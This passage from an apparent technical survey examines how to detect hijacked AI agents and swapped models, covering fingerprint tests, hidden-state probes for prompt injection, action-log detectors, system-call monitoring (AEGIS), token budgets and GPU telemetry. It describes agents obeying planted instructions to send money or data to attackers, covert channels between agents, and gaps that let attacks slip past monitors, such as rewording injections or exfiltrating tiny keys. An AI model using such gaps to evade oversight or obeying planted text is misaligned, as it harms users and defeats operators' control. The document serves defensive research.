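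Someone can also train a model to imitate another model's fingerprint, although in Wang and colleagues' experiment the imitation worked only in the situations used in training.

### Comparing an endpoint with its own past

An operator without a trusted copy of the model can compare an endpoint's current answers with answers saved earlier. Model Equality Testing works for this without modification, since the saved answers can serve as the reference. A difference shows that something has changed, though the cause may be an ordinary update.

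Such updates are common. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) uses this case to argue that a model's name doesn't determine which system a customer reaches.

They also examined an identifier that OpenAI attached to answers to show which backend configuration produced them. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 69,600 times across six model names. The identifier took between 37 and 223 values for each name, even for dated versions that customers treat as fixed. No value appeared in more than 19% of the answers for any name. Many of these changes may involve only hardware or serving software, so an operator who treated each one as a possible takeover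 would be investigating constantly.

Ristea and Mavroudis note that tests designed to tell different models apart often average out variation within one model, so they may miss a real change to it. An operator has to decide which changes matter before choosing a test, and collect a new baseline after each approved update.

### Whether fingerprints register a hijack

Fingerprints identify a model, and a hijacked instance is still the same model. When the triage agent in Google's repository followed a stranger's instructions, its weights, and presumably its writing habits, did not change. An instance that has left its assigned task, like the hijacked agent in Li's example, can still match its fingerprint because the fingerprint doesn't record the task.

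Planted text could still change how a model writes or which tools it picks, and a fingerprint might detect the change. None of the fingerprint tests described here compared a model before and after a prompt injection. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who changed only the system prompt of five small open models. They tried a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, and compared each model with and without the system prompt.

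The table shows how many models each test flagged. RUT ranks an endpoint's answers among those of a reference copy, and the LLMmap row is for an adapted version of LLMmap.

| Test | Blank space | Short sentence | Customer-service prompt | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 67% |
| RUT | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 53% |
| LLMmap | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 20% |
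| AgentProv | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues count all of these as false positives, because the model was the right one. These cases also show that a change of instructions can alter a text fingerprint, which matters when looking for a hijack. But Model Equality Testing flagged three of the five models because of a blank space, so an alarm from it is very weak evidence that the new instructions are malicious. Harmless changes are also common. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers, 44% departed from the model's official prompt format.

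AgentProv's 7% rate comes from one alarm in 15 trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 32%. The model it flagged had changed the format of its tool calls under the longest prompt.

The results in API-TAIL hint at something similar. One Qwen endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the threshold already allowed for a default system prompt. But with the main version of LINEUP, adding a system prompt raised the alarm rate little, if at all.

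This difference arises because the researchers chose questions and statistics that stay stable when the prompt changes, to avoid accusing honest providers. The less a test is affected by the prompt, the less it can reveal about whose instructions the model is following. LINEUP is the least affected, because the official model reads the same history as the suspect. If that history includes an email with planted instructions, the official model may follow them too, which would make the hijacked reply look normal.

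*The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) shows a related weakness in software fingerprints. It studies agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job. In one set of skills with planted instructions, the fingerprint of the altered text was still about 97% similar to the original's. The fingerprint correctly identified the skill as a modified copy of a known one, and could often show whether the text or the code had changed. However, a check of the skill's behaviour was better at telling whether the change was malicious.

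Fingerprint tests may also miss a takeover when the verifier sends the test questions in a new conversation and the planted text is in another conversation or in a memory that the questions don't retrieve. Even inside the hijacked conversation, the only sign may be a single tool call with a different account number, which is too little evidence for tests that need dozens or hundreds of answers.

To find out whether a fingerprint can detect hijacking, researchers would need to give the same model the same tasks, first with harmless text in its context and then with malicious text, and compare how often the test raises an alarm. The harmless text should be as long and varied as the malicious text. Otherwise, a test that only detects longer prompts could appear to detect hijacking.

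## Detecting a hijack from hidden states and action sequences

Researchers design most fingerprint tests to ignore changes in the prompt, but many takeovers begin with such a change. A monitor can check how the model's internal computations change as it reads, or what the agent does afterwards. Internal computations can reveal planted text before the agent acts on it, but only someone who runs the model can see them. Checking an action log doesn't require access to the model, but the agent may already have done some damage by the time the log shows a hijack.

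### Training a probe

For every token a model reads, each layer computes a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a single score. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether an agent had just read injected instructions.

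They ran eight open models, with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, on AgentDojo, the same simulated workplace that CAISI used for its hijacking tests. Some of the emails, files and other tool results contained planted instructions. They saved the agent's hidden state at the point where each reply would begin, and labelled it 1 if the latest tool result contained planted instructions and 0 if not.

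For a hidden state h made up of d numbers, the probe computes a score z and converts it to a probability p:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w and the constant b come from training. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the examples, where y is an example's label:

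loss = −[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

For an example labelled 1, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer. Running a probe takes very little extra compute because the model has to compute the hidden states anyway.

Most studies of probes report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Dong and colleagues trained on eight combinations of application, attack and system prompt, then tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer's AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979, depending on the model. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the test results to pick the layer.

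Probes suit open models best, since the providers of closed models don't share hidden states. But Dong and colleagues fed other models' transcripts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and a probe on its hidden states detected injections about as well as each model's own probe did. A customer might be able to monitor a closed agent this way. Planted instructions could distort the small model's hidden states, but they could not make it act, because it reads the transcript without generating any text.

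### Comparing hidden states before and after

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, take a different approach with a system called TaskTracker. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page. TaskTracker records the model's hidden state after it has read the request alone, and again after it has read the request and the page. The probe receives the difference:

Δ = h(request and page) − h(request)

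If the page contains an instruction, the model's internal record of its task should change differently than it would if the page contained only information. To strengthen the signal, TaskTracker wraps the text in a prompt for the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and records the hidden state just before the model answers.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probe on ordinary requests, such as trivia questions, planted in Wikipedia paragraphs, and used malicious instructions only for testing. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.99 on each of six models. In a harder test on one model, the clean paragraphs contained the same questions as the poisoned ones, but phrased as part of the text, for example with "you may be wondering", and followed by the answer. The probe's score fell to around 0.6 at two early layers but stayed near 0.99 at the later ones. The hidden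 states at the later layers apparently distinguish a question in a text from one put to the model.

TaskTracker did less well on a private collection of about 13,000 examples that included long documents, several languages and subtly phrased injections. It scored 0.934 there, and 0.989 after retraining on similar data.

The method also fits agents less well, because it assumes that a conversation consists of a trusted request followed by outside text, whereas an agent may read dozens of tool results for one request. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest handling longer conversations by putting each turn in that form. They also count any instruction in outside text that the model may follow as an attack, even a harmless one, because a model should never take instructions from data. That rule is reasonable for security, but enforcing it in an office inbox might raise a lot of alarms.

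### What a near-perfect score can hide

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, and this may not be the injection. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe on a Qwen model that browses the web by looking at screenshots. The probe distinguished screenshots with added banners containing malicious instructions from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the words on each banner with gibberish of the same length, in the same font and position. The probe did not reliably rank the malicious banners above the gibberish ones. It may mostly have learned to detect banners, though with only 20 pairs, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

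Li and colleagues also planted instructions in the text that accompanied the screenshots. Four simple facts about each step, such as the length of the prompt, perfectly separated these attacks from clean steps, while the probes scored only 0.705 and 0.771. But one of the four was the difference in length between the prompt and a clean copy of it, which is always zero when there is no attack and would not be available in practice.

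Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar weakness in text agents without using such a clue. They collected about 23,000 AgentDojo runs from each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

In the standard evaluation, which Dong and colleagues also used, the negative examples are other moments in attacked runs, either before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on to an ordinary tool result. AgentDojo's injections come at predictable moments and make the tool result longer, so Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers about the conversation, including the step number, the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool result. The classifier had no access to the model's hidden states or the words in the conversation, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared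 with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes. Using only the four numbers that describe position, it reached 0.80 to 0.86.

To find out what the probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath tested them on several versions of the same moment. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that is stored in a file. The versions differ only in what the file contains:

- In the real attack, a formatted block addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name asks for a transfer to another account.
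- The plain-text attack makes the same request without the block.
- The clean twin is the bill with nothing added.
- The harmless look-alike has the same formatted block, but the message inside only says that a planning review has moved to Friday.
- The harmless instruction asks a human reader to do something, such as bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe should flag only the two attacks. The standard probe's median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when it was tested against clean twins in the applications used for training. The probe had learned something about the injection, but also a lot about when injections tend to arrive.

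A probe can have a high AUROC against clean twins and still raise many false alarms. Suppose every attack scores between 0.9 and 1 and every clean twin between 0.6 and 0.8. The ranking is perfect, but a monitor that flags everything above 0.5 will flag all the clean twins. The standard probe showed a similar pattern with gpt-oss-20b, where it had an AUROC of 0.95 against clean twins but flagged 67% of them.

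This largely explains how the same kind of probe can look nearly perfect in one study and poor in another. Kale and Vishwanath followed the training method of Dong and colleagues and got similarly high scores on the standard evaluation, but the probe did poorly when they chose different harmless cases. Dong and colleagues respond to the earlier warning from Li and colleagues by showing that the gap between training and test scores narrows as the training set grows. That is good evidence that the probe is not memorising particular attacks. But the gap can't rule out a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test data, such as the position of the injection, because such a shortcut would not widen it.

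TaskTracker avoids part of the problem because it compares a conversation with itself, which removes most differences in position.

### Training with matched negatives

To fix this, Kale and Vishwanath added the difficult harmless cases to the training data. For each attack that used the formatted block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike, both labelled 0, and a plain-text version of the attack, labelled 1. They call the two harmless additions matched negatives. They also added the remaining moments from runs without any attack.

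They used a slightly different classifier from the standard probe, so they trained it separately on the old and new data to distinguish the effect of the data from that of the classifier. In the applications used for training, the new data cut false alarms on clean twins from 41–80% to 4–27%, depending on the model, and on look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. The standard probe had flagged 67–89% of clean twins, so changing the classifier also helped a little.

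The improvement depended on where the clean examples came from. Adding clean twins alone reduced the median false-alarm rate on twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced it only to 45%.

The table gives median results for the six models at the default threshold, which flags any tool result with a probability above 0.5.

| Probe | Applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
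|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Used in training | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Matched negatives | Used in training | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| Standard | New | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| Matched negatives | New | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

The probe trained with matched negatives still flags a third of harmless instructions in familiar applications, and such instructions are common in real email. It also relies partly on formatting. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats that had appeared in training only with real attacks, it flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% when trained on the old data.

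The probe may succeed in familiar applications partly because it has learned to recognise the attacker's bank account or email address, which AgentDojo keeps the same throughout an application.

### New applications and the cost of second checks

The results for new applications come from probes trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but the probe with matched negatives missed many more attacks, especially plain-text ones. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean twins, it caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

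A probe is usually a first filter. When it flags a tool result, a slower check follows, often by another language model that reads the conversation and takes about a second. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many of these slower checks a million tool results would require if 1% of them contained attacks. They also calculated what share of successful attacks (those the agent obeyed) the probe would have flagged. The estimate assumes that the slower check catches every attack it receives.

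| Applications | Threshold | Standard probe: checks | Standard probe: attacks flagged | Matched negatives: checks | Matched negatives: attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Default | 315,000 | 100% | 74,000 | 99% |
| Used in training | Set on training applications | 20,000 | 79% | 21,000 | 95% |
| New | Default | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
| New | Set on training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
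| New | Set on the new application | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

The thresholds in the second, fourth and fifth rows flag 1% of the normal tool results in the applications named. At one second per check, the default threshold in familiar applications would require about 88 hours of checking with the standard probe and 21 hours with matched negatives.

A stricter threshold makes the choice of training data less clear. In familiar applications, most of the rise from 79% to 95% came from changing the classifier, since the new one reached 91% with the old data. In new applications, the standard probe caught more attacks when the threshold came from the new application's own traffic. Kale and Vishwanath explain that such a strict threshold is above the scores of most clean twins, which hides the probe's weakness. An operator with enough normal traffic to set a threshold has reason to try both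 kinds of training data.

Even 21,000 checks would include at least 11,000 false alarms, because there are only 10,000 attacks in the million results.

A monitor may also not need hidden states. A simple filter that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool result, trained on the same matched data, flagged a median of 100% of successful attacks in familiar applications. In new applications, the filter flagged 87% and the probe 74% when the threshold was set on the new application. When the threshold came from the training applications, the filter flagged only 38% and the probe 82%. The probe was also better at catching plain-text attacks. The probe seems most useful where an operator has no local traffic to calibrate on.

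### Probes in Anthropic's products

Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath. They cite the company's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's safety tests.

ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying, when the company launched Claude Opus 5 in July, that attacks almost never succeed when it combines the model's own alignment, injection probes and Auto Mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code. His claim covers all three defences together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contribute.

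The model has also become harder to hijack. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, published by The Decoder, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic says its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, has classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and change Claude's behaviour when they find one. These figures cover only successful attacks, so they don't measure how often the monitors flag harmless text.

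An attacker who knows which probe is in use can optimise the planted text so that the model's hidden states look harmless. Li and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their study, as do Kale and Vishwanath. Dong and colleagues tested their probes against two adaptive attacks, and the probes still scored at least 0.956. In one attack, they repeatedly rewrote the injection and kept the versions that hijacked the agent. In the other, they asked the model not to represent the attack internally. They didn't select text for its effect on the probe's score in either attack, so the results provide little evidence of how well the probes would detect an attacker who does.

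### Exposure and obedience

Most of these probes detect exposure, meaning that the agent has just read planted instructions. In a takeover, the agent also acts on them. In Kale and Vishwanath's runs, agents obeyed the formatted attack only 9% to 30% of the time, depending on the model, so most correct alarms from an exposure probe would be for agents that were about to ignore the attack.

Hidden states don't cleanly separate agents that carry out an injected request from agents that only read it. Abdelnabi and colleagues had another model judge whether each injected request had been carried out, and TaskTracker's measure of drift was similar either way. Dong and colleagues found strong signs of exposure in the hidden states of agents that went on to obey the injected request. They call this a knowledge–action gap because the hidden states contain information that doesn't reliably affect what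 the agent does.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, trained probes on nine open models to detect obedience directly, by separating hijacked runs from normal ones on AgentDojo's banking tasks. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probes caught between 86% and 100% of hijacked runs.

These probes may still be detecting that an agent has read an injection rather than that it has obeyed one. Three of the nine models obeyed the injection in every scenario, so their normal runs can't have included any in which the agent read an injection and ignored it. For those models, a probe that detected only the presence of an injection would have scored just as well. The probes also tended to work better when the tool result arrived than when the model was committing to a tool call. For Qwen3-14B, detection was 97% at the earlier point and 53% at the later one.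 One might expect the opposite if the probe were measuring a decision to obey. A better test would compare agents that obeyed an injection with agents that read the same injection and ignored it.

Exposure is still worth detecting because there is little time to react. In Zhu and colleagues' hijacked runs, the agent made the malicious tool call in its next action between 89% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. An operator can remove a suspicious tool result or ask for a second check before the agent makes that call.

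When Dong and colleagues' probe fires, the system starts the model's reasoning with a short warning about injections. On a set of difficult tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. A false alarm does less harm in this design because the agent can keep working after the warning.

### Reading the sequence of actions

The clearest evidence of obedience is what the agent does next. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents a detector that reads the log of a run and needs no access to the model. Each step includes the tool the agent called, the arguments, the reasoning the agent gave and the result.

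DriftNet uses an existing language encoder to turn the text of each step into 768 numbers. It adds four more numbers that describe any email addresses or web links in the step's arguments, including whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A small neural network with under two million parameters then processes all the steps together, so its assessment of each one depends on the steps before and after it.

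In one example, a banking agent looks up the fees on a loan, and the tool's reply includes a false policy that customer information must go to an outside address for review. The agent's action is still harmless, so the four extra numbers are all zero. They change in the next step, when the agent adds the outside address as a beneficiary.

DriftNet outputs the probability that a run was hijacked and a label for each step. The label marks the step as benign, as the point where an injection entered, as a hijacked action, or as an injection that the agent resisted. An operator can use these labels to see which actions to undo and which source to distrust. Unlike a single alarm, the labels also distinguish an agent that only encountered an injection from one that followed it.

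Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested DriftNet on AgentDrift, their own collection of 12,536 synthetic runs. None of the task templates in the test data appeared in training. In a full hijack, every action after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent follows the injection for one or two steps and then returns to its task. In a delayed hijack, the agent works normally for a while before acting on the injection. The table compares DriftNet with a simple classifier that counts outside recipients, suspicious keywords and similar features.

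| Type of hijack | Test runs | Detected by the simple classifier | Detected by DriftNet | Entry point found exactly by DriftNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 450 | 90.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Partial | 208 | 11.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Delayed | 117 | 17.1% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The simple classifier does well only when there are many malicious actions to count. DriftNet outperforms it on the other two types, which suggests that reading the steps in order helps.

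DriftNet also raised few false alarms. It flagged 8 of 525 ordinary runs (1.5%) and none of the 218 in which the agent had resisted an injection. The hardest harmless cases were runs with legitimate content that resembles an attack, such as a real security warning. It flagged 6 of these 204 runs (2.9%).

Changing the threshold would not reduce the errors much, because DriftNet was usually confident when it was wrong. It gave 11 of the 12 missed hijacks a probability below 0.12. In nine of the 12, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, so the misses are probably due partly to the data.

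The test runs also all came from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and none has more than 11 steps. They include no traffic from real agents and no attacker who knows about the detector. DriftNet checks recipients against a list of contacts, so it might do worse in a deployment without one, but the researchers have not measured this.

The collection also contains a shortcut. Each run takes place in an invented setting with its own people and companies, and runs from the same setting tend to have the same label. Guessing from the setting alone is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the more common label. DriftNet reads the names in the text, so it could have learned some of these associations. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge this and recommend testing on anonymised runs and unfamiliar settings. They argue that the shortcut can't explain how DriftNet finds the exact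 step at which an injection entered. This seems right, since every step in a run shares the same setting.

DriftNet has so far processed only completed logs. It could in principle score a run in progress, but hijacked agents often act immediately, so even a live version might raise the alarm only after the first malicious action. DriftNet also depends on the harness to record every action accurately, whereas evidence from the operating system can reveal actions the harness missed.

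Other systems intervene while the agent is running. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe MELON, which compares the agent's next action with and without the user's task. If the agent would take the same action without the task, the tool results are probably driving it. AttriGuard reruns the agent with altered versions of what it has read to see whether untrusted text caused a tool call. These checks come closer to establishing the cause of an action, but they require control of the running agent and extra computation.

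DriftNet and the injection probes look for planted instructions in tool results. In the ADK case, they might have caught the stranger's text when the triage agent read the pull request. But the privileged agent received its instructions as a prompt from an approved account, and these detectors treat the prompt as trusted.

### Comparing an agent's words with its tool calls

An agent's account of its work can differ from what it did. AgentTrust, a tool described in Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), looks for such differences by sending test requests to the agent. It bases the requests on the agent's published description of its skills, such as an A2A Agent Card.

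A weather agent's role includes some requests, such as giving the weather in Paris, and clearly excludes others, such as scheduling a meeting. The most revealing requests fall just outside the role, such as asking how much snow Boston had last winter, which requires historical records rather than current conditions. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how well the agent kept to its role. AgentTrust then checks the trace, the log of tools the agent used.

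Suppose the weather agent receives a request outside its role and replies that it can only help with weather. The answer alone would earn a high score. But if the trace shows that the agent called an undeclared tool before refusing, AgentTrust reduces its entire trust score to zero. The opposite mismatch occurs when an agent answers a question about today's weather without calling its weather tool. AgentTrust infers normal tool use from the agent's calls on requests within its role.

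Red Hat reports no detection or false-alarm rates, and AgentTrust handles only single exchanges. Agents with dozens of tools are hard to test because the sample requests may never trigger some of the legitimate tools. The model that scores the answers could also share the agent's weaknesses.

As with fingerprint tests, a hijacked agent could also pass because the test requests never bring up the planted text. Comparing what the agent says with the tools it calls during its real work would be more informative, and a call to an undeclared tool would still be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. But a hijacked payment agent might call its usual payment tool with a different account number and truthfully report that it had made a payment.

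## Monitoring system calls, network traffic and compute use

A hijacked agent can leave an action out of its report, and a harness can fail to log it, but the operating system still has to open any file or send any data involved. A monitor at the operating system level can check what the agent did without relying on its report. The hardware provides further evidence because every computation takes time and electricity.

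| Measurement | Where a monitor can take it | Possible sign of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | Operating system | The agent reads another project's data |
| Programs started | Operating system | An agent that writes summaries starts a file-transfer program |
| Connections and bytes sent | Operating system or a network device | Data goes to an unfamiliar address |
| Tokens read and generated | Model server or billing record | A short task uses many extra model calls |
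| Response time | The customer's own clock | Answers arrive faster than the claimed model could produce them |
| Processor time | Operating system or GPU counters | The GPU is busy when the agent has no work |
| Power | A meter on the supply cable | The server uses more energy than its declared work needs |

These measurements bear on two questions. The first is whether the workload fits the claimed model, which matters if somebody has replaced the model or is running another one beside it. The second is whether the agent's use of resources fits its assigned task, which matters if the right model is following the wrong instructions. An agent uses about as much computing to email a file to a stranger as to a colleague, so evidence on the first question may not help answer the second.

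### AEGIS

*Attestation is All You Need* presents AEGIS (November 2026), a monitor for agents on supercomputers. AEGIS limits each task more narrowly than the agent's permissions do, to handle cases like Li's example, in which an agent with valid permissions strays from project A's files into project B's.

This limit is the constraint profile, a signed list of what the agent may do. The profile covers five areas:

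- the files the agent may read or change, and how much data it may handle
- the network addresses it may contact, and how much it may send
- the tools it may use
- its running time, memory and machines
- the projects and agents with which it may share data

A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS ties the profile to the job's number in Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler, so an attacker can't substitute a looser profile. In Li's example, the profile would list project A's directory but not project B's.

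AEGIS monitors the agent's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, to track six calls: those used to open a file, read, write, connect to another machine, send data over the network and start a program. Linux has several hundred system calls, so tracking only six limits what AEGIS can detect.

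Every second, a collector on each machine records what the agent accessed, its byte counts and a hash of its process state. The collector signs this record and sends it to a central verifier, which checks it against the profile using fixed rules. The verifier also sends random challenges so that a machine can't delay its reports, and it records its decisions in a log that reveals later changes.

These bundles describe what the agent has done since it started, which a hardware attestation report doesn't show. The fixed rules determine only whether each action falls within the profile, while a classifier of action sequences estimates how suspicious a run looks.

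The verifier combines the bundles from all the agents on the cluster. If one agent writes to a file and another reads it within a set time, the verifier reports a possible covert channel. Agents that legitimately work together also pass files this way, so their profiles have to list which of them may share data.

Depending on how serious the violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke the agent's credentials.

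### Four attacks in three trials each

The researchers tried four kinds of attack on a 256-core server, three times each. AEGIS detected all of them in every trial.

| Attack | What gave it away | Bytes sent before detection | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in shared project files | Forbidden file and unapproved address | 68 | 500.27 ms |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | Unapproved address | 50 | 500.13 ms |
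| Instructions returned by a compromised tool | Sensitive file and data-transfer rule | 519 | 500.19 ms |
| One agent collects data and another sends it out | Forbidden file and cross-agent rule | 503 | 500.19 ms |

The delays are nearly identical because each attack began halfway through a one-second reporting window. An attack that began just after a report would go unnoticed for almost a second. With reports every 100 milliseconds the delay fell to 50 milliseconds, and with reports every 10 seconds it rose to 5 seconds.

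The byte counts reflect the size of the test payloads, not the maximum possible loss. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could move about 60 megabytes in half a second. The trials also repeated the same four attacks, so they give little evidence of how AEGIS would handle an attacker who had studied the profile.

In a separate simulation, the researchers removed one check at a time. AEGIS detected three of the four attacks after losing any one of its volume limits, sensitive-file checks, cross-agent correlation or list of known injection phrases. With only rules about file paths, it detected none. Each simulated attack seems to depend on one particular check, so the results show that every check can matter but not how often each would in practice.

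AEGIS's list of injection phrases is a weak point because it is off by default and an attacker can reword an instruction to avoid it. In the live trials, the compromised-tool attack also broke rules about files and data transfer, but a version that followed those rules might go undetected.

Simpler defences did worse on the four simulated attacks. A monitor for data leaks, a file-access audit and a strict sandbox each detected two. Software that checked each agent separately for unusual behaviour detected none.

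The verifier used about 0.04% of processor time when monitoring every second. In tests that only repeated one system call, the kernel hooks added 24% to the time for opening files and 28% to the time for reading them. Real programs spend most of their time on other work. In a simulated mixed workload, the total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4.0% with 500.

### No alerts in 42 harmless actions

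AEGIS raised no false alarms when tested on six harmless workflows totalling 42 actions. The workflows included authorised collaboration between agents and a report that came close to its data limit.

To see how high the false positive rate could still be, suppose each action has the same probability p of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others. The chance of no alarms in 42 actions is (1 − p)⁴². The largest p compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

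(1 − p)⁴² = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/42) ≈ 0.069

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 7% per action. At that rate, an agent taking 200 actions a day would cause about 14 false alarms daily, some of which might suspend its job.

Actions in one workflow are unlikely to be independent, because they share a profile and a single omission could trigger several alerts. Counting the six workflows instead of the actions gives an upper limit of about 39% per workflow. The study also ran in the simulator, so it did not test the live collector on the many incidental files that real programs open.

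### Small thefts and permitted actions

A volume limit can stop an agent from copying a large dataset, but some secrets are tiny. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, which is less than AEGIS let out in any of its four live attacks. Encoded as Base64 text, the key is still only 44 bytes.

Lowering the limit on outbound traffic wouldn't stop an agent from sending out a key. An agent sends text to its model provider throughout its work, and one ordinary request may contain thousands of bytes, so any limit high enough to allow that traffic would also let a key through. A rule against opening the key file is more useful because it applies before the agent has the key. If the agent opens the file anyway, the operator can at least see from the log which key to replace.

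Monitoring does not flag a hijacked agent that stays within its profile. The payment agent that sends money to the wrong account still contacts its usual service and transmits about the usual number of bytes. AEGIS can detect the connection but can't read the encrypted payment details. In the ADK case, a strict profile might have exposed an attempt to run unusual programs or read the stored access token, but the triage agent's comment to the privileged agent would have looked like any other.

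*Attestation is All You Need* acknowledges that the protection is only as good as the profile and recommends human review where security matters most. As with ControlValve's graphs of permitted calls, a narrower profile also blocks more legitimate work. If a language model drafts the profile, it should do so before it sees any untrusted text, because instructions planted in that text could make it widen the limits.

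### Budgets for tokens and spending

Operators can also limit how many model calls an agent makes and how much it spends. This would catch a hijacker who uses the agent for a large job of their own, as long as the counts are accurate.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system that ties each charge to a signed request. In the paper's example, a user allows at most two model calls, one to draft a summary and one to check it, but the harness makes a third. The company that routes the calls might also use a cheaper model than it bills for, or charge twice for one call and leave out another.

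With TokenProv, the user signs limits on tokens, calls, retries and spending. The harness, routing company and provider then sign each handover, and an auditor matches every call the provider accepted to exactly one receipt. Any party that kept a signed handover can give it directly to the auditor, which can expose a call missing from the bill. In a test with an adaptive attacker, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attack queries, even though every query had valid signatures. TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request.

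The guarantee covers only calls whose signed evidence reaches the auditor. TokenProv also checks the bill after the work is done, so it may identify a misused agent too late to stop it. If a hijacker uses the two permitted calls for a different task, the totals stay within budget.

### Counting the GPU's work

GPU activity gives some evidence of which model is running. To produce a token, the GPU loads the model's weights from memory and multiplies by them, so it moves more data and performs more operations for a larger model. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes up about 34 megabytes in a 16-bit format, while a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix takes up about 8.

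*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses this relationship to check a model's size without seeing its weights or the customer's text. The system reads the GPU's performance counters and rejects the provider's claim if it finds a model that would fit the readings but contradict the claim.

sept-usc's *Wave*, the public code for the system, contains tests for both kinds of error. In one set, the provider promises a minimum size. When the promised minimum is 75% of the model's true size, an alarm is a false positive. When it is 125%, the model is too small, and the lack of an alarm is a false negative. Another set tests a promised maximum against an operator who splits large calculations into smaller ones to make the model look smaller. The tests cover three types of NVIDIA GPU, but the code's documentation gives no error rates.

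A model's size is weak evidence of its identity, because an attacker can retrain the model to contain a backdoor without changing the number or shape of its weights. The retrained copy should produce nearly the same readings. WAVE is better suited to catching a provider who substitutes a much smaller model.

WAVE is also too slow for anything but occasional checks. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), the tool that reads WAVE's counters adds between 1,200% and 5,300% to the running time, so an answer that normally takes one second would take 13 to 54 seconds.

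The same paper instead uses nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide, including memory use, power, temperature and clock speed. Its classifier samples them once a second, with no measurable slowdown, to detect whether a GPU is secretly training a model. This could expose an attacker retraining a model on a server meant only to answer questions. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that classifiers of this kind lose accuracy when the operator disguises the workload.

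### Token counts and response times

Response time can reveal a missing computation that a mathematical proof does not detect. In the Hollow-LLM attack, a provider pads a small model with weights that have no effect, so that a valid proof describes a much larger model. Gong and colleagues made a 6-layer model pass as a 12-layer model twice as wide. A real model of the larger size took 2.4 times as long as the 6-layer model to process the prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text.

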